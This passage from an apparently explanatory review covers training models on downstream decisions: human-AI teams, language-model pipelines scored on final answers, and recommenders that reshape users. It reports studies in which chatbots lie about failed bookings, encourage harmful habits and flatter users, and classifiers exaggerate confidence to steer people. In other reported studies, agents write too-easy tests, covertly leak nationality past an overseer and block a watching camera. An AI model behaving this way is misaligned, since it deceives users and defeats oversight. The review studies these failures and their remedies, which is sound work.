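| | Program alone (F1) | Program and annotator (F1) | Hours per 30-second video |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | – | 94.5% | 1.05 |
| Restrained | 93.4% | 96.9% | 0.91 |
| Zealous | 90.9% | 96.8% | 0.73 |

The zealous program performed worse on its own, but it saved annotators the most time and helped them miss fewer faces. An annotator can delete a false track with two clicks, but adding a missing face can mean drawing and adjusting boxes over many frames. The two programs also used different tracking software, so the threshold was not the only difference between them.

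The annotators then marked 12 more videos without suggestions. Those who had worked with the restrained program were slower on the hard videos than those who had never had help. The less experienced annotators accounted for most of this difference. A loss that measures only the assisted decisions would not include this slowdown.

### Real people and the assumed user

Bansal and colleagues did not test their classifiers on people. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) had 180 participants play the accept-or-solve game with distorted photographs, but varied the pay instead of the classifier. With ordinary pay, participants accepted 73% of the recommendations on images where the classifier usually did better than people, and 22% on images where people did better. Participants adjusted in the right direction, but without the sharp threshold that the formula assumes.

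When participants earned a bonus for every image they solved correctly themselves, overall acceptance fell from 51% to 13%. But many chose "solve" and then entered the program's answer (45%, compared with 17% under ordinary pay). Some of them may have agreed with the program, though several said they did this for the bonus. Choosing "solve" therefore doesn't always mean judging independently, and a person's accuracy (a) can depend on the advice.

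Experts depart from the formula too. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average.

Mahmood, Lu and Yin, in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*, base the training weights on the person's confidence instead of the classifier's. They assume that people follow their own judgement when their confidence C is above some threshold and otherwise take the advice. If that threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, a person takes the advice with probability 1 − C, so each training example gets that weight. The weights don't depend on the classifier's output, so they stay fixed during training. Bansal and colleagues had considered reweighting examples by the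 classifier's confidence, but their early analysis suggested that training would oscillate.

Mahmood and colleagues tested the method on 130 participants, who sorted photographs of five kinds of object and five dog breeds.

| | Standard classifier alone | Weighted classifier alone | People with standard | People with weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 86% | 63% | 82% | 86% |
| Dogs | 61% | 71% | 55% | 64% |
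| All | 73% | 67% | 68% | 75% |

This is direct evidence that a less accurate classifier can lead to better human decisions. But Mahmood and colleagues stopped training both classifiers early, at about human accuracy, because a fully trained one would have been far more accurate than people.

If people don't respond to confidence as the formula assumes, even a loss based on counted points can favour exaggeration. Suppose someone distrusts the program and accepts only reports above 0.9, under the original scoring. In the 80% case, this person solves the problem themselves for 0.5 points if the classifier reports its confidence honestly, whereas they accept its answer and average 0.6 if it reports 0.95. Training on the outcomes would then teach the classifier to steer people by overstating its confidence.

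In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) deliberately exaggerated the confidence displayed with advice. They fitted neural networks to thousands of records of people changing their answers after advice, then used these networks to find the best way to adjust the displayed confidence. The adjustment made the advice look much more certain without changing the recommended answer. In tests on new participants in Britain, final accuracy with the exaggerated advice was 8.5 percentage points higher when people identified the period of a painting and 1.7 points higher when they identified cities.

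The advice was right about 90% of the time on these tasks, much more often than people were without it, so following it more closely usually helped. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the method can mislead users and do not recommend it for practical use. Participants got no feedback on individual questions, so they had little chance to discover the exaggeration. People who use such a program for months might learn to discount its confidence, which would make the fitted networks out of date.

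Informative confidence can help people without being exaggerated. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment with 110 participants in which four of the five AI advisers were 66% accurate but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Across those four groups, people's final accuracy ranged from 67% to 78% and was higher when the confidence was more informative.

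A more realistic model of the person can create new reasons to steer. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) assumes that people ignore advice when they feel confident, but also trust the program less if it contradicts them in those cases. Suppose people are wrong in 10% of the cases where they feel confident. In the harder cases, they are wrong 50% of the time and the program 20% of the time. If the program always agrees with them in the confident cases, they follow all its advice in the hard ones and are wrong in 20% of them. If it contradicts them whenever they are confident but wrong, they ignore those corrections and follow only 90% of its advice in the hard cases, where their error rate rises to 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 50% = 23%. Training on this model therefore rewards a classifier for endorsing people's mistakes when they feel confident.

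Amin and colleagues instead train two classifiers, one to agree with people where they feel confident and the other to be accurate where they don't. The person sees the advice of whichever classifier is more confident. In simulations based on earlier human data, this raised team accuracy to 75.1%, compared with 70.9% with a single classifier trained on the same model of people. The two classifiers were right 82.6% of the time on their own, so the simulated people would have done better by always accepting the advice.

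In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) use records of people working with AI, rather than an assumed formula for human behaviour, to predict the final answer and the truth for each way of presenting the advice. The program applies penalties for mistakes and for consulting a person only afterwards, when it chooses whether to ask and what to show. A developer can therefore raise the consultation penalty without retraining if specialists become busier. The method needs records that cover each kind of presentation. In one of its three tests, a simulator produced the human responses.

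## Language-model pipelines trained on the final answer

Many systems built from language models answer a question in several steps. One model turns the question into search queries, a retriever fetches passages, another model selects or summarises the useful ones, and a last model writes the answer. Some pipelines also run code or call other tools. Each part is a component, and the parts after it are its decision stage. Developers usually have many questions with known answers but no record of the best query or summary for each one, so the final answer is often the only output they can score.

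### One score for many parts

Suppose someone asks which river runs through the city where Marie Curie was born, and the pipeline answers "the Seine" instead of "the Vistula". The query writer may have searched for the city where Curie worked, the retriever may have returned a page about Paris, or the answer writer may have overlooked a correct page about Warsaw. The score is zero in all three cases. Working out how much each part contributed to the score is the *credit assignment* problem.

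Developers can't pass a gradient back through the pipeline because the components exchange text. A small change in a model's weights usually doesn't change the words it chooses, just as a small change in travel times usually doesn't change the route.

Policy gradient methods don't need such a slope. They can train each component on the final score, just as they train chatbots on a reward model's scores, but the signal is noisy. If a better way of writing queries raises the share of right answers from 40% to 50%, each version needs about 200 runs before the difference is twice its standard error. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) notes that a shared final reward also gives two components the same signal even when one of them contributes little or does harm. It instead estimates how the final result would change without one component's contribution.

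### Local rewards that follow the final score

Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *OPTIMAS*, give each component k a *local reward function*, r(x, y), which scores the component's output y for its input x. Their condition is that, for any two outputs y and y′ for the same input,

if r(x, y) ≥ r(x, y′), then E[R | y] ≥ E[R | y′].

R is the final score, and E averages over the random behaviour of the components downstream. The local reward scores a query by the answers the query leads to, so despite its name it stands in for a decision loss.

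To train a component's local reward function, Optimas runs the pipeline up to that component and samples two outputs from it. It then runs the downstream components several times with each output and averages the final scores for each. For example, if search query A leads to the right answer in three runs out of four and query B in only one, A becomes the preferred output. The local reward functions learn from these pairs with the same loss used to train a chatbot's reward model. They share one language model, Llama 3 8B, with a separate output layer for each component.

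Optimas can then improve a component without running the whole pipeline for every attempt. It picks the prompt with the highest average local reward, trains a model's weights by reinforcement learning, or samples settings such as the number of passages to retrieve, favouring those with higher local rewards.

The condition compares outputs for one input at a time, but a new prompt affects every input. Suppose a new prompt raises the local reward by 3 and the chance of a right answer by 10 percentage points on one question, but lowers them by 1 and by 40 percentage points on another. The condition holds for both questions and the average local reward rises, but the pipeline gets worse. This can't happen if the local reward is proportional to the expected final score, a relationship Wu and colleagues derive under an assumption about how the pairs get their labels.

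As a safeguard, Optimas keeps a change only if it raises the final score on validation data. The experiments used 20 validation inputs, which makes this a weak filter. A change that makes no difference on average but flips the result at random on four of the 20 inputs passes 31% of the time.

### Five pipelines

Wu and colleagues tested Optimas on five pipelines and compared it with several other methods.

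| Task | Trainable parts | Comparison score | Optimas | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a shopper's next item (Amazon) | Session analyser, candidate profiler, final chooser | 21.2 | 24.2 | 14.3% |
| Medical questions (PubMedQA) | Two model selectors, context analyst, problem solver | 67.9 | 69.1 | 1.8% |
| Biomedical search (STaRK-Prime) | Text scorer, relation scorer, their weights | 41.4 | 50.5 | 22.1% |
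| Multi-step questions (HotpotQA) | Question rewriter, information extractor, number of passages, hint generator, answer writer | 44.9 | 50.5 | 12.4% |
| Programming (BigCodeBench) | Code writer, test writer, final code writer | 35.7 | 38.9 | 9.0% |

Wu and colleagues report an average gain of 11.92% over the best rival method. But they measure the Amazon gain against the untuned pipeline, although a policy gradient method scored higher, at 21.9. They measure the BigCodeBench gain against TextGrad, although the untuned pipeline scored higher, at 36.7. Using the higher scores lowers the average gain to about 10.6%.

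Some of the test sets are also small. The Amazon test set has 99 shoppers, so the gain over the untuned pipeline is three more correct predictions. The BigCodeBench test set has 70 tasks, and the gain there is fewer than two tasks.

Optimas was the only method that improved all five pipelines. TextGrad, which rewrites prompts using a language model's criticism, lowered the Amazon score to 20.9, and DSPy, which searches for better instructions, lowered it to 18.2. On BigCodeBench, TextGrad, DSPy and a method that imitates successful runs all did worse than the untuned pipeline. The Amazon comparison favours Optimas because TextGrad and DSPy changed only the last component's prompt, while Optimas could also train the weights of the other two models. All three methods used about 700 to 800 pipeline runs on average.

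The local rewards ranked pairs of outputs in the same order as the final score 78% of the time. GPT-4o, given 20 examples of good and bad outputs, did so 50% of the time, no better than chance. It is evidently hard to tell how useful an intermediate output will be just by reading it. In controlled tests on two of the pipelines, more accurate local rewards also led to larger gains in the final score.

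In the HotpotQA pipeline, the answer writer's local reward was higher for shorter answers. Optimas changed the prompt to ask for at most 10 words, and the final F1 score rose from 0.32 to 0.36. F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer, so extra words lower it even when they are true. The component had learned to write answers that score well, which may not be the answers a person asking the question wants.

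### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Wu and colleagues prove that Optimas converges to a point where no change to a single component can raise the expected final score. Changing two components together may still raise it. For example, switching a query writer from keywords to full questions might help only if the answer writer also switches to a different prompt.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
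|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 60 | 40 |
| Full questions | 50 | 80 |

Keywords with prompt A score 60. Changing only the queries lowers the score to 50, and changing only the prompt lowers it to 40. Optimas would reject both changes and keep the original pair, although the best combination scores 80.

The proof also assumes that each update finds the best setting for its component, and that this setting is unique. In practice, Optimas tries a few prompts or takes a few training steps, guided by local rewards that misrank about a fifth of the pairs. Wu and colleagues note that the method would reach the best overall combination of settings if the final score met a further mathematical condition, but they don't show that real pipelines meet this condition.

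### Rewards that go out of date

A local reward is only valid for the pipeline that produced its training pairs. Suppose the answer writer performs poorly when given more than a few passages, so the query writer's local reward favours narrow queries. Once the answer writer learns to handle 20 passages, broad queries lead to better answers, but the old local reward still favours narrow ones.

Changing one component also affects those later in the pipeline. If the query writer switches to broad queries, the hint generator receives passages unlike those its local reward was trained on, and the scores of its hints become less reliable. In route planning, by contrast, the planner stays the same while the component trains.

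Optimas therefore updates the local rewards after each accepted change. It runs a few fresh inputs, builds new preference pairs, mixes them with stored pairs and continues training. It also keeps each change to a component small, so that the local reward scores only outputs similar to those it was trained on. On the Amazon pipeline, the first set of pairs took 120 full runs, the updates took 100 and validation took the equivalent of 93, so the updates accounted for about a third of the total.

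The ablations give little evidence on how much these updates help. Each varies one setting, and none turns the updates off. On HotpotQA, updating with 10, 20, 30 or 40 fresh inputs gave final scores of 0.277, 0.282, 0.266 and 0.253. Trying 3, 5, 7 or 10 prompts per step gave 0.282, 0.195, 0.297 and 0.241. The second set of scores rises and falls erratically, which suggests that the noise is larger than the differences within the first set.

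### Retrievers trained on answers

Another approach is to train only the part that searches. *s3* (2025) rewards a search model by

accuracy with its documents − accuracy with ordinary retrieval,

where the same language model writes both answers. The search model gets no credit for a question that the answer writer would have got right anyway.

In *Agentic-R*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a retriever for a search agent, a language model that alternates between reasoning and searching. For each query, they had the agent continue to a final answer from each of 20 candidate passages. Passages that led to the right answer ranked first, and a larger model's relevance ratings broke ties. They then alternated between training the agent with the new retriever and training the retriever on the new agent's queries.

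With this retriever, the agent answered exactly right 45.0% of the time on average across seven question sets, compared with 41.8% with the best other retriever. The gain was only about 2 percentage points for two other agents that had not trained alongside this retriever. Two retrievers that other researchers had trained for single-search pipelines often did worse than an ordinary similarity-based one, so training on answers seems to fit a retriever to a particular kind of pipeline. Performance rose for two rounds of alternating training and fell slightly in the third.

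Zeng, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *CoSearch*, trained a search agent and a document ranker at the same time. Average F1 was 0.568, compared with 0.533 for Search-R1, an earlier agent with a fixed retriever. Training the ranker accounted for less than half of that gain, since the team's agent reached 0.546 with no ranker and 0.553 when trained with a fixed one.

The ranker's reward depends on the final answer and on a local signal, which measures whether a passage containing the right answer appears near the top of the ranking. When the ranking is poor even though such a passage is available, the reward uses only the local signal, because the agent's own mistakes would add noise. Both teams tested the effect of removing each signal.

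| | *Agentic-R* after one round (exact answers) | *CoSearch* (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals | 42.3% | 0.568 |
| Without the final answer | 41.1% | 0.560 |
| Without local relevance | 40.6% | 0.552 |

The differences are small, but in both cases losing the local signal hurt more. This fits the credit problem, because relevance gives a clearer signal about one component than the final answer does, even though the final answer measures what the developer wants. However, *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG* (2026) reports that training retrievers with judgements of whether passages support the answer did not reliably improve their rankings.

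### Training several components together

*Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains a query rewriter, a passage selector and an answer writer, all on the F1 score of the final answer. The three share one language model, and the retriever stays fixed. On three question sets, the trained pipeline scored 1.8 to 2.7 F1 points above the best competing method.

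Chen and colleagues took several steps to keep training stable. They first trained each component on examples of its job, and they penalized the model for moving far from that starting point. They also penalized badly formatted selections, overlong answers and the use of more than four sub-questions. They limited the selector's output to document numbers and a few fixed symbols.

Components that train together can also compensate for one another, so the value of each depends on what the others have learned. Leaving the selector out of the joint training did less harm than leaving out any other component. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the answer writer learning to ignore irrelevant passages. A pipeline trained without a selector scored 47.9 on HotpotQA, against 48.3 with one.

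Training can also become unstable when components share an average. Many reinforcement learning methods reward an output for beating the average score of a group. Suppose a pipeline calls its search agent only on hard questions, where the final score averages 0.3, while the average over all components is 0.5. A search that leads to a score of 0.4 is better than usual for that agent but is treated as below average. *Dr. MAS* (2026) gives each agent its own average and spread, which produced the most stable training and the best final performance of the versions tested. *CoSearch* has a related problem, because each run produces different queries, so the ranker's outputs aren't directly comparable. It compares only rankings for similarly worded queries, and F1 fell to 0.549 without this grouping.

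*The Trace Is the State* (2026) assigns credit by running every alternative output through to the final reward. Optimas builds its pairs in a similar way, but *The Trace Is the State* uses the results directly instead of training a local reward, which can go out of date. There is still little research on credit in such systems. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) counts 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, of which only six concern several agents.

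### Do the intermediate texts stay readable and true?

Training on a final score rewards a query, hint or summary for being useful to the next component, whether or not it is accurate. The experiments on Optimas, *CoSearch* and Chen and colleagues' pipeline mainly measure final scores, rankings and cost. They don't measure whether the intermediate texts remain true or easy for people to read. The closest evidence comes from the written reasoning of single models.

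Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proved that rewarding only the final answer puts no limit on how far a model's reasoning can drift from ordinary human language, whereas training on written examples does. The proof shows that drift is possible, not that it will happen. They then trained three small models on school mathematics problems and had other models guess each one's answer from part of its reasoning. For Llama and Gemma, reasoning trained only on final answers was less useful for guessing the answer than reasoning trained on examples. For Qwen there was almost no difference, probably because it could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering.

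Llama and Gemma models from different runs of answer-only training were also worse at following each other's reasoning than models trained on examples. If messages between components drift in the same way, replacing one component with a copy from another run could break a pipeline. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2020 experiment in which word meanings shifted when language models learned to play communication games together. A fixed retriever probably limits such drift in queries, because queries still have to match ordinary documents, but it doesn't constrain hints passed between trained models.

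There is more evidence on whether search agents use what they find. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) had a language model judge the steps of agents trained on final answers. On HotpotQA, Search-R1's queries followed from its reasoning in 82% of cases, but its reasoning used the retrieved passages properly in only 56%. On simpler questions, a version with an extra reward for correct formatting used the passages properly in 24% of cases, against 69% for the standard version. Accuracy did not reveal this difference, since the version with the formatting reward scored slightly higher (48.8% against 48.0%). *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes the same problem in medical question answering, where a model retrieves evidence, ignores it and guesses from memory.

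Zhou and colleagues then added a small reward for using the evidence, phasing it in after a first pass through the data that trained on answers alone. Average accuracy over seven sets of questions rose from 43.1% to 44.7%, and proper use of evidence rose from 61% to 70%. The gain in use of evidence may be overstated, because the same model supplied the reward and measured the improvement. When the extra reward applied from the start of training, use of evidence reached 77%, but accuracy was only 43.3%.

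## A content recommender that changes its users

A news or video recommender trains on clicks, and what people click on next month depends partly on what it shows them today. In a question-answering pipeline, the right answers used for training, such as which river runs through Warsaw, stay the same whatever the system outputs. The recommender's component is a model that predicts which items each person will click on. Its decision stage is the feed, which puts the items predicted most likely to be clicked at the top.

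A recommender can therefore steer its readers, changing them until they are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for any change in an algorithm's data caused by its own behaviour. A recommender can cause such a shift by changing who uses the service, for instance if inflammatory articles drive moderate readers away, or by changing what the remaining readers like.

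Such a shift can be welcome. When a collision warning works, the driver brakes and the predicted collision doesn't happen. The shift is a problem when a developer wants better predictions about existing readers but the recommender changes the readers instead.

### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve the model's score. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough data and a large enough model, training would teach the learner that behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it ends up behaving that way.

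Suppose a site's sports fans click predictably and its other readers don't. Driving the others away would make the recommender's predictions more accurate, so an incentive to do so is present. The incentive stays hidden if training only compares each prediction with the current reader's click, because training then ignores how today's recommendations affect who visits next week. But if the developers run 20 versions for a month and keep the most accurate one, they may choose a version that lost its unpredictable readers. The incentive is then revealed, although a model may still not act on it, perhaps because it is too hard to learn which articles drive people away.

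Harmless behaviour in a complicated system therefore doesn't prove that the incentive is hidden. Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests" simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

### A wrong forecast that pays off later

The first test is the prediction task from the opening section. A model forecasts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so zero is the best forecast for each. But if the model forecasts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers otherwise have a variance of 1, the expected squared errors are as follows.

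| Forecast for the second number | Error on the second number | Error on the first number at the next step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 1.36 | 0 | 1.36 |

Gradient descent follows the slope of the current error, which pulls the second forecast towards zero. The benefit of forecasting 0.6 comes one step later, when the calculation treats the first number's variance as given, so the incentive is present but hidden.

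The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point in the next round. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent to maximise only the current round's reward, so it should defect. Cooperation counts as failure because the agent gives up current reward to increase the next round's reward.

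### Copying the best learners

With ordinary training, learners almost never failed either test. The outer loop that led models to steer was *population-based training*. At regular intervals, it replaced the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusted settings such as the learning rate. It ranked learners by their error or reward on the last step of each interval.

Suppose one learner happens to forecast 0.6 for the second number. By the end of the interval, its earlier forecasts have made the first number easy to predict, so its expected error is 1.36, compared with 2 for an honest learner. Population-based training then tends to copy it. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners and found that large populations with short intervals often failed the tests. A large population is more likely to contain a learner that does well by changing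 its data, and short intervals give that learner more chances to be copied.

The performance measure stayed the same, but the selection process now evaluated learners after their earlier outputs had taken effect. To check this explanation, Krueger and colleagues replaced the copying with an outer loop that used a policy gradient to maximise total reward over the whole interval. With this loop, agents learned to cooperate only when the interval was longer than one round.

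Population-based training also produced cooperation when it copied learners after every round, so the length of the interval isn't the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent's choices are correlated from round to round, so even a single round's score reflects earlier choices. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last round too, so it earns 0, while a habitual defector earns −0.5.

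Q-learning, which here averages the rewards that followed each action, can fail for the same reason without an outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, a Q-learning agent meant to optimize only for the current round mostly cooperated. This happened only when Krueger and colleagues gave the agent a particular starting state and an artificial first memory.

### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues next simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step, a reader arrives, a small neural network chooses the top article, and the reader clicks on something. Two things then change:

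- Readers of that type become more likely to visit, in proportion to their interest in the top article.
- Their interest in the top article's topic rises, whatever they clicked on.

The second rule imitates the *illusory truth effect*, in which people find a claim more believable if they have seen it before. These rules guarantee some shift, so the experiment tests only whether population-based training increases it.

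With population-based training, using 20 learners and copying every ten steps, accuracy rose faster than with ordinary training. The mix of readers and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a site typically had only one type of reader left. Population-based training came with less shift than ordinary training at accuracies below 60%, and with more shift only above that level. Apparently a learner has to predict fairly well before selection can favour it for changing its readers.

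### Swapping the environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping* to hide the incentive again. Each learner starts in its own copy of the environment and moves to the next copy after every step. If there are more copies than steps between selections, no learner returns to a copy before the next selection. In the forecasting test, a learner that forecasts 0.6 is still penalized for its error, but the next learner to arrive gets the easier target, so honest competitors score better.

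This reduced failures in both unit tests to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with copying after every round, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

On the simulated news site, context swapping barely affected how fast or how far the readers changed. The copies of the site start with identical readers but diverge, so one may end up with mostly sports fans and another with mostly politics readers. A learner swapped between copies therefore keeps encountering readers who need different predictions, whereas in a unit test the best behaviour is the same in every copy. Krueger and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for environments that diverge like this. A real service could rotate its models among groups of users, but those groups would differ from the start.

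### Training for long-term engagement

Some recommenders use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over many visits, which gives them a direct incentive to change their users. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared this with *myopic* training, which maximises only immediate engagement. The paper's simulated users act more predictably when they have certain preferences, and predictable users are easier to engage.

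The table gives totals over a simulated run. The first column measures how well the chosen items matched the user's preferences at the time. The other two measure how well the same items matched the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have developed with a random feed.

| Training | Engagement | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
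| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-term training got the most engagement, but from items users would not have valued without the recommender's influence. Myopic training pushed users towards the same region of preferences, but less strongly. A recommender can therefore change people even when its incentive to do so is hidden.

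The penalised versions maximise the sum of all three columns. For long-term training, the penalty reduced engagement by about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. Training against a model of users learned from past records worked nearly as well as training on the simulation's "real" users. But Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation to reward manipulation, so it doesn't show how often real recommenders manipulate people.

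### Chatbots that train on their users' reactions

Chatbot developers have started to use similar signals. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model learned to respond to failed flight bookings by saying that they had succeeded, or by suggesting that the trip was a bad idea.

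In simulated therapy conversations, some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their harmful habits. Even when only 2% of users did this, the chatbot learned to recognise them from the conversation and encourage their habits, while treating everyone else properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity mostly missed this. In booking conversations, filtering the training data with another language model stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of booking.

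Most of these behaviours exploit users without changing them. In one experiment, though, the chatbot's advice affected whether users tried something harmful, such as smoking. Those who did had a good experience and gave later replies higher ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, so more users tried it. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic. They found harm even with conversations of only one or two turns, so a short horizon doesn't make user feedback safe. Training over up to ten turns was too unstable to add much.

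*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from real users. Users gave a heart emoji to about 0.1% of chatbot replies, and the researchers at Meta trained a reward model to predict which replies would get one. They then trained chatbots partly on the reward model's scores and tested each chatbot on at least a million prompts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
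|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart when they end a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot trained with the highest weight learned to end conversations unnecessarily, sometimes saying goodbye turn after turn. This is a mild form of steering, since the chatbot creates the moment when people tend to give hearts. Han and colleagues measured reactions, so the trial doesn't show whether the users changed.

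### Product testing as an outer loop

A company that tests several versions of a product and keeps the most successful one is also running an outer selection loop. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update, among other changes, added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. Some expert testers felt something was off, but users in a small trial liked the new version, so OpenAI launched it. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout.

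Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that by then, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes New York Times reporting that the company overruled the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone because tests showed users kept coming back.

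Return rates, like scores at the end of an interval, partly measure what earlier outputs did to people. A high return rate can mean that people find a chatbot useful or that they have come to depend on it. But judging outputs sooner also has drawbacks. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

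### Who or what changed?

On a real platform, it is hard to tell whether a recommender has changed its users or only learned more about them. Suppose a video service underestimates how much someone likes cooking videos. It rarely shows them, so it gets little evidence of its mistake. If it promotes them for a week and the person clicks, it may keep recommending them afterwards, even though the person's tastes haven't changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) attributes the long-run effects of temporary feed changes to this kind of learning.

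Recommendations can also change what people post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that when feeds rank posts by engagement, people learn which kinds spread and write more of those. This could matter even if a feed has little short-term effect on any one reader's beliefs. Studies disagree about how large that short-term effect is.

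A feed with high engagement may not match its users' values. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study that found X's algorithm favours posts that conflict with users' stated values, possibly because users reply to posts they dislike. The finding is about what the feed shows, so it isn't evidence that users' values changed.

### Myopic training with human approval

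If the trouble comes from rewarding a model for later consequences, a developer can leave those consequences out of the reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose doing this without making the model short-sighted. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the immediate reward, the other terms are later rewards, and γ is the discount. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", maximises

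r₀ + A,

where A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what it leads to. For a recommender, r₀ could be a click and A a reviewer's opinion on whether the article is worth reading. Later clicks would earn nothing, so changing the reader's tastes to get them would not pay.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has no incentive to control later situations or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent does. The MONA agent still has an incentive to make the overseer overrate the action. They compared the two kinds of agent on three tasks, none of which involved a recommender.

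| Task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Wrote tests that were too easy, so poor programs passed | Lower measured score, better programs |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hinted at nationality through the summary's tone | Decided without using nationality |
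| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | Pushed in one box |

In the loan task, nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training therefore scored higher than is possible without using nationality, and MONA scored about as high as is possible without it. For a neural-network version of the camera task, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports cheating rates of 91.5% for ordinary training and 0% for MONA, based on the original team's data.

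MONA also rules out good strategies that the overseer can't recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they think the risks are still low enough to manage with monitoring.

MONA also does not prevent cheating that is rewarded within a single step. Flattery can get an immediate thumbs-up, so MONA alone would not have prevented ChatGPT's behaviour in April 2025. Its protection is also limited to the training run. If a company trains several models with MONA and keeps the one with the highest return rate, that selection can still favour a model that changes its users, as population-based training did.

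The method also needs a source of approval. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a fixed model made from the loan summaries, the agent learned to pass hints about nationality to that model. Heath replaced perfect approval with simple classifiers trained on examples. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. It had few chances to cheat because it failed most of the time, and Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment.

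### Influence that people want

People often use recommenders because they want to change. Someone may want to learn to enjoy jazz or understand an opposing political view, and a system that only served existing tastes would be little help. Krueger and colleagues distinguish removing a model's incentive to change people's preferences from giving it an incentive to preserve them. If the model has neither incentive, good arguments can still change people's minds. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty based only on initial preferences would reward a system for keeping people as they are, which is one reason they added the comparison with a random feed.

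*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting a recommender's influence on preferences instead of banning it. A developer would estimate how far a person's preferences under the recommender differ from those they would have developed under some baseline, then cap both the total difference and the shift in any one step. The result depends heavily on the baseline, and the right baseline varies with culture and with a person's stage of development. A random feed is easy to simulate, but it doesn't reflect how people's tastes normally develop.

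*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways to define what a system should aim for when it can influence people's preferences. Each may either allow undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. Suppose one person is bored by classical music and another by gambling videos. A year later, each loves what used to bore them and is glad of the change. A rule based on their original preferences rejects both changes, and a rule based on their new preferences approves both. A developer who wants to accept the music but reject the gambling needs other information, such as how each habit affects the person's finances.

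## A forecaster whose advice decides what happens

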